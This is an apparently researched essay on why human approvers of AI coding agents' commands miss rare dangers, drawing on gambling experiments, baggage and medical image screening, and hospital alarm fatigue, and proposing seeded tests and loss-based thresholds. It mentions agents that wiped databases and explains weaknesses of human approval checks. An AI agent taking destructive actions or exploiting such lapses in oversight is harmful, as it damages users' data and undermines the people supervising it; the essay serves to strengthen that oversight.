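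For approvers, sampling error probably matters most. Under prospect theory, people can overweight a small probability, but they give no weight to an event with a probability of zero. After 1,000 requests, 82% of approvers will have seen a danger rate of zero. Better information from outside their own experience would help these approvers. If the problem were mainly weighting, they could know the correct rate and still act as if it were lower.

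Choices alone also can't show whether people are shrinking the probability or the loss. The expected-loss rule multiplies the two, so someone who treats a 10% chance as 5% chooses the same way as someone who treats a loss of 32 as 16. Cubitt and colleagues separated the two effects by estimating how each participant valued different sums of money. These valuations did not differ significantly between the groups, but the weights on the probabilities did. So experience seems to make people treat a rare outcome as less likely, not as less important. However, participants in these gambles could only win money, up to £16, so the finding is only indirect evidence about disasters.

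Blavatskyy proposes a simpler account, in which people choose whichever option will probably turn out better, regardless of the size of the possible loss. According to Blavatskyy, this rule correctly predicts the majority's choice in Barron and Erev's gambles. An approver who followed it would approve every action, because approving turns out better 4,999 times in 5,000, whether the remaining case costs $500 or $200,000. But the majorities were often only about 60%, so many choices went against the rule.

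### People who have both the odds and the experience

Most approvers have information from both description and experience. They have heard of agents that wiped databases, and their own agent has never done it. In an experiment that Erev describes, participants chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They knew the odds from the start. In the first five rounds they saw no results and chose the gamble 49% of the time. From the sixth round on, they saw the results of both options. After five rounds with results, they chose the gamble 65% of the time.

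Erev calls this a reversal, but the starting point was close to an even split, so the more useful figure is the rise of 16 percentage points in the share taking the risk. The share rose even though people already knew the odds and learned nothing new about them from the results. After five rounds, 77% of participants would have seen no large loss. Neither option was a mistake, since both had an average loss of 1, but the experiment makes it doubtful that stating the odds once will protect an approver for long. However, Hertwig and Erev cite an experiment in which feedback brought the weight people gave to stated probabilities closer to the correct one.

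The timing of a warning may also matter. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, asked 62 people to choose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half were warned of these odds before they started. The other half were warned after 50 rounds and also told, "This has been true since the beginning of the game."

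By the second half of the experiment, everyone in the analysis had read the same warning and had only safe results, because the researchers left out four people who had lost the $15. The order of the warning and the safe results would not matter to a person who weighed the evidence evenly. Yet people who got the warning late chose the risky button 19% more often in those last 50 rounds than people who got it early. The difference is weak evidence by itself (*p* < 0.10), but Barron and colleagues found the same pattern across a series of five experiments.

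They suggest that an early warning gets more weight because it is the first thing people learn, and because it leads them to begin cautiously and they tend to carry on as they began. Neither group was necessarily choosing badly, since the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one. The experiment shows that a warning's timing changes how much it influences people, but it doesn't establish how much influence a warning should have.

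Barron and colleagues see a similar pattern in medicine. In 1995 US regulators ordered a prominent warning on cisapride, a drug for stomach and bowel problems. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. Existing patients had a better reason to rely on their experience than the laboratory participants did, because someone who has taken a drug safely for a year has learned something about how their own body responds to it. An approver's month without a failure is weaker evidence, because the next command may have nothing in common with the previous thousand.

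A company that wants approvers to take a warning about deletions seriously should therefore give it before their first prompt. Another warning may have little effect on people who have already had months of safe approvals.

### Small losses and catastrophes

The largest loss in the 2004 experiment was 32 points, or 64 cents. Barron and colleagues used losses of up to $15, most of what a participant could expect to take home. No experimenter can ethically make people lose $200,000 or the only copy of their company's records, so the percentages in these studies do not predict what approvers will do.

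Higher stakes lead people to sample more outcomes before choosing. When Hau and colleagues (2008) multiplied the payments by ten in one experiment, participants drew a median of 33 outcomes, compared with 11 for other participants, but a gap of 13 points remained. People may also weigh a serious loss differently once they know about it. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that people judge high-stakes gambles less optimistically than low-stakes ones, and distort probabilities more when the outcome is emotional, such as an electric shock. An approver who vividly imagines losing the customer database may well give that possibility more weight than a student in an experiment gives to losing 64 cents.

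The size of the loss, however, does not affect the chance of encountering a danger. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, 82% of approvers will have seen no dangerous requests after reviewing 1,000, whether the potential loss is a few cents or the whole company. Reviewing three times as many requests, just as Hau's participants sampled their buttons three times as often, would only lower that share to 55%.

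The laboratory task also leaves out most of what an approver does. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) describes it as a simplification in which people choose repeatedly between two options and see numbers as feedback. Participants have nothing to read before pressing a button, whereas an approval prompt may contain the name of a live server, and an approver who notices it can refuse that request and allow the next one. The gambling experiments therefore can't show how often people overlook such a clue, but they do bear on whether someone whose requests have always been harmless will think the next one worth reading. Participants also lose their own money, while an approver's mistake often harms an employer or a customer.

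### Frequent small penalties

Kahneman and Tversky's result seems to support rare but severe punishment. If people would rather lose 5 for certain than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, fining one careless person in 1,000 a large sum should deter more carelessness than fining every careless person a little. Erev and colleagues expect small, frequent fines to work better once people have some experience, because nearly everyone who breaks a rarely enforced rule will find that nothing happens.

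The arithmetic is the same for penalties on approvers as for the dangers. Suppose skipping a prompt saves an approver $1 of time. A $1 penalty every time has the same expected cost as a $50 penalty one time in 50, or a $5,000 penalty one time in 5,000. With the $5,000 penalty, 82% of people who skip 1,000 prompts never pay anything, so they learn from experience that skipping is free. Only 2% of people facing the $50 penalty get through even 200 prompts without paying.

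Hertwig and Erev apply the idea to medical staff who are supposed to wear gloves when taking blood. They expect severe but rare sanctions to fail, because staff will learn that nobody gets caught. Hertwig and Erev would instead authorise every team member to stop and gently remind a colleague who skips the gloves, which is a mild penalty that comes almost every time.

There is little evidence for this remedy. Hertwig and Erev report that it has produced stable increases in precautionary behaviour, but they cite unpublished work by Erev and colleagues. Even if the increase is real, penalties may have little to do with it, since a reminder also helps people who had forgotten their gloves. The problem the remedy addresses is better documented. Many Israeli drivers who had paid for a car radio with a detachable front panel, to protect it from theft, stopped detaching the panel within a year.

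Carelessness is also harder to see in an approver than in a nurse without gloves, but a company could reveal it with seeded tests. If one prompt in 50 were a known dangerous command that the software would never run, an approver with 50 prompts a day would see about one test a day and could get a short message after each miss. The penalty would have to be for missing the test, not for approving too much, or approvers could avoid it by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests would also need a small, immediate penalty.

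## Experiments on searching for rare targets in luggage and medical images

Baggage screeners and radiologists have to find the danger in an image before they can act on it, whereas participants in the gambling experiments had nothing to inspect before they pressed a button. In experiments on this kind of visual search, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which is the prevalence effect mentioned earlier.

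### Missed tools and hasty key presses

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing end each search sooner, often before they have time to find the target.

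In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) cite these results but explain them differently. They suspected that people had noticed many of the missed tools but had already pressed the key for "no tool" out of habit. To test this, they showed 20 people 1,400 pictures of everyday objects such as toys, birds and clothes, and asked whether each picture contained a tool. Ten of the 20 could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

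| Pictures with a tool | Missed by people without the extra key | Missed by people with the key, before corrections | Missed by people with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people with the extra key corrected well over half of their misses without being told they were wrong, so they must have seen those tools. People without the key also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, as if they knew they had missed it.

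Fleck and Mitroff's experiment was too small to establish their conclusion that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. Each person saw only 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, and the final miss rate there was still 10%, compared with 4% at the highest prevalence. False alarms in the same group fell from 0.80% to 0.03% as tools became rarer, which suggests that people became more reluctant to report a tool as well as quicker to press the wrong key.

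Later researchers found that the correction key helps less when the search is hard. In difficult searches, neither a chance to correct answers nor a request to confirm them removed the effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). In another test of the haste explanation, Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the bags, so that "yes" became the habitual answer (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). False alarms went up, but people did not answer "yes" any faster, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

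Some approvals are surely slips of this kind. Fleck and Mitroff suggest letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt. A permanent deletion can't be undone, but an agent that waited ten seconds before running an approved deletion would give the approver a similar chance to take back a "Yes".

### Trained screeners and very rare items

In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, so their training had not protected them from the prevalence effect. The improvement lasted into the fifth set, when banned objects were rare again, though by then the screeners had also had more practice.

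Few laboratory experiments use a prevalence below 1%, because each participant would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Adam Biggs later avoided this problem by analysing data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of these items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

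Players seemed to respond to how often each particular item appeared. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms, where cancer may be present in about one in 100 but any given sign of it can be ten times rarer. Dangerous commands also come in many kinds. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous and there are ten equally common kinds of danger, each kind appears once in 50,000 requests. An approver who answers 50 requests a day would see a given kind about once in 1,000 working days.

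### A higher threshold for saying yes

In signal detection theory, someone can miss more targets because their sensitivity falls or because their decision threshold rises. The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of danger, which is stronger on average when a target is present, and that the viewer reports a target when the impression is stronger than their threshold. *Sensitivity* is the difference between the average impressions from images with and without a target, measured in standard deviations, so lower sensitivity means that targets look more like everything else.

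The results from Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key are consistent with a higher threshold when tools were rare. If the impressions follow normal curves, sensitivity was about 3.7 both when half the pictures contained a tool and when 2% did, but the threshold rose from about 2.5 standard deviations above the average harmless picture to about 3.2. That rise alone takes the miss rate from 10% to 31%. These estimates are rough because each condition produced only about half a dozen false alarms.

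*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The standardised shift in the threshold was 1.8, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large. The average change in sensitivity was 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small studies tended to report bigger threshold shifts, possibly because some studies with weaker results went unpublished, so the true shift may be smaller.

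The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues' results therefore suggest that many laboratory experiments overstate the effect on approvers, who seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start putting more items in the rare category.

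People searching an image also have a second threshold, which determines how long they look before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A searcher can miss a target by giving up before noticing it, or by looking at it and dismissing it because they require too much evidence. Likewise, an approver can miss the danger in a long command by skipping half of it, or by reading all of it and deciding that it is probably fine.

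### How high the threshold should be

Raising the threshold when targets become rare can be the right response. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears in dangerous requests than in harmless ones. Before looking, the odds that a request is dangerous are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking. Refusing is worthwhile when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. That gives a threshold of

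likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

This is the expected-loss rule again, except that a refusal counts as a cost only if the request was harmless. Suppose one request in 5,000 is dangerous, a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $200,000. The threshold is then 4,999 × (10/200,000), or about 0.25.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
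| $200,000 | 0.25 | Unless the evidence is at least four times as common in harmless requests as in dangerous ones |
| $50,000 | 1 | On any evidence of danger, however weak |
| $10,000 | 5 | If the evidence is more than five times as common in dangerous requests |
| $500 | 100 | If the evidence is more than 100 times as common in dangerous requests |

With $200,000 at stake, severity should outweigh rarity, so the approver should refuse by default and approve only after seeing something reassuring. In the earlier example, the name of a live server appeared in half of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A request without that name has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which is still above the 0.25 threshold, so the approver needs stronger reassurance, such as a recent backup or proof that the command only reads files.

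The high miss rates in the laboratory are therefore not necessarily mistakes. When the share of pictures with a tool falls from 50% to 2%, the first part of the formula rises from 1 to 49. By the earlier rough calculation, Fleck and Mitroff's participants raised their threshold about 19-fold, which is less than rarity alone would justify. They had heard that it was imperative not to miss a tool, but a miss had no consequences for them. An approver who makes the same adjustment when a customer database is at stake gives severity too little weight.

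Rewards can partly offset rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied by target than when all targets earned the same reward. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Several reviewers who miss the same danger

Having a second person check each request adds little if the same dangers fool both reviewers. If each reviewer misses 30% of the dangers and their misses are independent, only 9% will get past both. But Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 test of pairs of searchers, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Anthropic's figures hinted at a similar overlap between people and its classifier.

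Taking a majority vote can increase the share of rare targets missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The students knew the prevalence in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority answer from seven randomly chosen judgments of each picture produced even more misses.

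If three judges each miss a target with probability *m*, independently of one another, their majority vote misses it with probability

*m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*).

If three judges err independently and each has a miss rate *m* of 30%, their majority vote misses 21.6% of targets. If *m* is 51.1%, the majority misses 51.6%, and with seven judges it misses about 52.4%. Voting makes the judges' more likely answer even more likely, so it increases misses when that answer is usually wrong.

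An organisation that fears one catastrophe more than many delays could let any single reviewer stop an action. If seven reviewers each missed 51.1% of dangers independently, all seven would miss the same danger less than 1% of the time. But if each also refused 3% of harmless requests, together they would block 19% of them. Real reviewers who see the same screen and the same long run of safe requests will all miss the same danger more than 1% of the time. Reviewers with different information, such as the programmer and the person responsible for the database, may be less likely to miss the same dangers.

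### Feedback with more targets in it

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. For that remedy, participants searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. At intervals, they also searched ten short bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and received feedback. With these bursts, they missed rare targets no more often than common ones. Chen and Howe explain that false alarms also rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. The benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen images.

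Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In their field experiment, 290 people judged images of white blood cells. The researchers wanted labels for two-thirds of the images. Participants received no feedback on these, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers and were used to give feedback and determine the prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

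Participants who saw more cancerous cells in their feedback missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and flagged about 10–15% of the healthy ones. Raising that percentage brought the two error rates much closer together. This is preferable if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it doesn't show that anyone got better at recognising cancer.

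Prizes may explain part of the result. Only the feedback images counted towards a participant's score, and participants couldn't tell which images those were before answering. The best way to win was therefore to judge every image as if half of them were cancerous. A company that scored approvers only on seeded tests would give them the same incentive.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Half of the participants in the field experiment used a slider to estimate the probability that a cell was cancerous, instead of answering yes or no. When cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback, averaging nine of these estimates missed far fewer cancerous cells than counting nine yes-or-no votes, which missed 28%. A person who estimates a 40% chance would vote no, but their estimate still raises the average.

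Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities, using the images with known answers. Their correction turns a stated probability *q* into a new one, *f*, by the formula

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) + β.

The number α makes answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, correcting each person's answers separately backfired, raising individual misses to 58% while lowering false alarms to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that one person's answers to a modest number of known images don't provide enough data for a stable correction.

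They then averaged nine of the corrected answers and applied the same formula to the averages, which were much too low. For example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. After this second correction, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

These miss rates depend on treating anything below 50% as healthy, which makes sense only if both errors cost the same. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $200,000, the right cut-off is about 0.005%. This suggests that approvers could estimate the chance of harm and software could compare it with losses the organisation had set in advance. An estimate of 1% for the $200,000 database would then trigger a refusal, even if the approver felt that 1% was nothing to worry about.

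The correction would be much harder to reproduce, because it needs several judgments of each request and many requests with known answers, whereas a coding agent usually waits for one person's judgment. The experiment also does not show that people can tell a chance of one in 200 from one in 20,000.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have for years tested screeners by planting fake threats. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake image.

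*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests with fake threats, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It also used the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fake threats were more likely to catch the real items.

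A score based on a few tests is a poor measure of an individual screener's performance, because some fake threats are much easier to spot than others. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needs about 100 tests for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the screener. By the formula they use, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 tests, and 0.9 would take about 390.

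Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six fake threats, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to detect, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of the fake threats without these alignment flaws, instead of 11.7%. Both miss rates are far below the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command, but these screeners are trained, know that the system is monitoring them, and see fake threats regularly.

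The main limitation of training is that people get better at finding only the kinds of target they have practised on. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra images with known targets into a search for two rare targets, the letters T and O. When all the extra images contained one letter, people found more of that letter in the real images, but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often.

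The seeded images helped even without feedback, apparently because targets now seemed more common. Without feedback, though, they helped only with the letter that appeared in most of them. Unlike Wolfe and Epping, Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but the letters in Becker's experiment were so easy to tell apart that people made hardly any false alarms at all.

Chen and Howe compared seeded tests with a second reviewer. In one arrangement, two volunteers searched each image and a third person settled disagreements, as in one Australian breast-screening programme. In the other, only one volunteer searched each image, and the time saved went on extra images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, volunteers given these extra images spent an average of 22.8 seconds before reporting that there was no target,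 up from 13.5. They seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and neither experiment gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity. With only seven pairs in each, the experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

### How commands differ from images

An X-ray of a bag usually contains the evidence a screener needs, even if it is hard to see, but the text of a command such as `npm test` often doesn't show what the command will do. Practice can't help approvers find a fact that isn't on the screen, so tests with planted dangerous commands would only teach them to guess if the decisive fact is missing.

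Short commands also involve little visual search. An approver can read `rm -rf data` in a second but has to know what it does and whether anyone needs the folder. Many misses in images happen because people stop searching too early, and this explanation fits a 200-line script better than a single line.

Screeners and approvers also differ in what they can do about a suspicion. A screener who suspects a bag sends it for a hand search, which settles the question with little effort, while an approver who suspects a command can usually only reject it. An option to check first, such as listing the files a deletion would remove, would make false alarms less disruptive and so justify acting on weaker suspicions. Screening is also the screener's main task during a turn at the machine, whereas an approval prompt typically interrupts a programmer working on something else.

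None of these experiments involved reviewing commands, but Caruso and colleagues cite prevalence effects in tasks as different as matching faces and spotting road hazards. Approvers therefore probably also need more evidence to judge a command dangerous when dangerous commands are rare. The size of the effect on approvers is unknown.

### Seeded tests in an approval queue

At the rate suggested earlier, one test in every 50 prompts, an approver would complete about 100 tests in 100 working days. That is enough for a first indication of how well they detect danger, but too few for a decision about their job. Scores for a whole team would become useful much sooner.

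The tests would have to cover many kinds of danger, such as deletions, leaked passwords, payments and changes to access rights, because practice on one may not help with another. They would also need variety. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied has two libraries of fake threats, each with about 1,000 images, and replaces at least 10% of the images every year. A repeated command is easier to recognise than a repeated image of a knife in a different bag, so an approval queue would probably need to replace its tests faster. Test commands should also use plausible names from the approver's own project, or people will learn to spot the tests instead of the dangers.

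The software must also keep the agent from mistaking a refused test for a refusal of its own request. After the approver answers, the software should say that it was a test and then show the agent's real request. The queue should also include harmless commands that look suspicious, so that an approver who refuses everything doesn't get a perfect score.

With the earlier figures, 100 tests in 5,000 requests would cost about $100 of reading time. If the tests raised the share of dangers caught by five percentage points, they would save an average of $10,000 when the database is worth $200,000. That would cover the tests and up to 990 extra false alarms at $10 each. If the database is worth only $500, the same improvement would save $25, and the tests wouldn't be worth running.

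## The 39-fold overdose and hospital alarm fatigue

Hospital software, unlike an X-ray image, often points out the danger. Prescribing systems warn doctors about excessive doses and bad drug combinations, and bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or breathing changes. Most of these warnings need no action, and staff who have dealt with thousands of them respond less and less, which is known as alarm fatigue. In 2013 a doctor and a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) dismissed warnings about an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets, and a nurse gave the tablets to a 16-year-old boy.

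### How one tablet became 38½

Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, interviewed everyone involved and built a book, *The Digital Doctor*, around the case. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he explains that the boy normally took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) traces how the order went wrong. A pharmacist asked the prescribing doctor to change the original entry to 160 mg, or one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the system kept the earlier order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, which must have been about 38.5 kg. Some accounts, including UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), round the number of tablets up to 39.

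The doctor then received an alert that the order was an overdose, and she clicked out of it (Wachter, *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*). Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts" (PSNet, *Alert Fatigue*, 2019). She had many other tasks waiting and assumed that this was another clinically insignificant alert (passage from Wachter's book in EyeWorld, 2017). The display gave her little reason to think otherwise, since the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy (Seegert, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, 2015).

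The pharmacist also received an overdose alert and dismissed it. Four pharmacists shared a room the size of a camper van, and alerts came up for about half of medications. A $7 million robot then packed the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on.

The nurse noticed that something was odd. She was filling in on an unfamiliar floor and had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a drip. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she scanned the first tablet's barcode, and the system prompted her for 38 more. Wachter told Perna (2015), in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor*, that the scan ended her doubts.

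The scan should not have reassured her, because it compares the tablets with the order and gives the same result whether the order is right or wrong. In the previous section's terms, its likelihood ratio was 1. The doctor's and pharmacist's approvals were better evidence, but much weaker than they looked, because both had dismissed their alerts. The boy had no reason to object, since his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

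The nurse misjudged how likely the order was to be wrong. By the expected-loss rule, she should have asked even if she was 99% sure the order was right, because a question would have taken a minute and caused some embarrassment, and an overdose could have killed the boy. The pharmacist's error is harder to classify. Seegert reports Wachter saying that everyone saw what they expected to see, which suggests that nobody noticed the dose. But Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog after reading the book, recalls that the pharmacist trusted the doctor and assumed the dose was part of a new protocol. A clearer display would help only if the pharmacist hadn't noticed the number.

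Similar errors have killed patients elsewhere. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a rehabilitation facility that ordered 625 micrograms of the heart drug digoxin for a patient who should have had 62. The pharmacist saw a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and overrode it without calling the doctor. At another hospital, a pharmacist missed a fatal overdose of a blood-pressure drug despite an alert. PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* reports that the pharmacy director told inspectors pharmacists were inundated with false alarms.

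### How many alerts there are, and how many matter

In one month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists received 160,000. At ten seconds each, the pharmacists' alerts would take 444 hours, or nearly the hours three full-time employees work in a month.

Bedside monitors produce far more alerts. PSNet cites a 2014 study in which the monitors at 66 intensive-care beds generated more than two million alerts in a month. PSNet puts the rate at 187 per patient per day, but two million a month is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the lower figure presumably covers only audible alerts. One nurse answered "Silence" when asked what would make them worry about a patient.

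Doctors override most drug alerts, dismissing them and going ahead with the order. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that override rates for drug interaction alerts range from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. High rates aren't inevitable, though. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, doctors accepted 71% to 78%, depending on the type of visit (*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*).

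Doctors can also override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. But the most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, they followed the advice in most of these overrides. Some may have just picked a convenient reason. One eye doctor told EyeWorld that whenever a certain alert requires a justification, they enter "Benefit outweighs risk."

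*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that older studies estimated about 72% to 99% of intensive care alarms to be false or need no action, while more recent reviews put the share as high as 94%. Staff at a German university hospital put it at only 56% (*A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians*).

The figures disagree partly because they count different things. A false alarm reports something that isn't happening, such as a racing heart when the patient is brushing their teeth. A non-actionable alarm may be accurate, but the problem passes in seconds or somebody is already dealing with it. One study cited in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports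 that 5–13% of monitor alarms lead to a clinical response. These findings are compatible because a valid alarm can still be non-actionable. The same is true of an approval prompt that correctly warns of a deletion when the file is worthless.

### A good alarm for a rare danger

If danger is rare, most of the alerts from even an accurate alarm will be false. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off for 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are dangerous and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or 1.9%, are real.

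In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of dangers detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds. Reducing false alarms raises it much more than improving detection, which hardly helps. Even if the system caught all 100 dangers, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real.

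| False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous | Real alarms if 1 in 5,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 16% |

An alarm that is wrong 98% of the time can still be very useful for identifying dangerous requests. In the first example, 94,910 requests raise no alarm, and only five of them, about one in 19,000, are dangerous. A request that sets off the alarm is therefore about 350 times more likely to be dangerous than one that doesn't. The person answering the alarms can't easily see this, because they deal with the 4,995 false ones and never see the requests that raised no alarm.

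An agent that asks permission for every action is worse than this alarm, because a prompt appears whether or not the action is dangerous.

### Answering alarms as often as they are right

People respond more often to alarms that are more often right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. Someone who does this answers about half the alarms from a system that is right half the time. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

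If people matched in the same way when only 1.9% of alarms were real, and chose which alarms to answer at random, they would answer fewer than two of the 95 real ones. Nearly all the benefit of the detector would be lost. However, matching may not continue at such low rates.

Matching at random is a mistake. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that answering a real alarm prevents, and *C* the cost of answering. If someone answers a share *r* of the alarms, the average gain per alarm is

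*r* × (*qL* − *C*).

When *qL* is greater than *C*, every extra answer is worthwhile, so the best *r* is 100%. When *qL* is smaller, the best *r* is zero. Setting *r* equal to *q* is never better than the better of these two. The same is true of betting on an outcome that occurs 70% of the time. Always betting on it wins 70% of the time, whereas betting on it in 70% of rounds and against it in the rest wins only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes this kind of matching as an apparently instinctive response that people may be able to overrule.

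Whether to check every alarm or none depends on the size of the possible loss. If 1.9% of alarms are real and checking one costs $1, checking every alarm is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about $54. With a $200,000 database at risk, each check is worth about $3,700 on average. A person who matches their response rate to the share of real alarms may have the odds exactly right, but they underweight severity because they answer the same share of alarms whether $54 or $200,000 is at stake.

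But a low response rate can be sensible if people use other information to choose which alarms to answer. A nurse who can see the patient brushing their teeth can safely ignore the heart-rate alarm. If 10% of alarms matter and the nurse answers exactly those, the matching 10% response rate reflects perfect performance.

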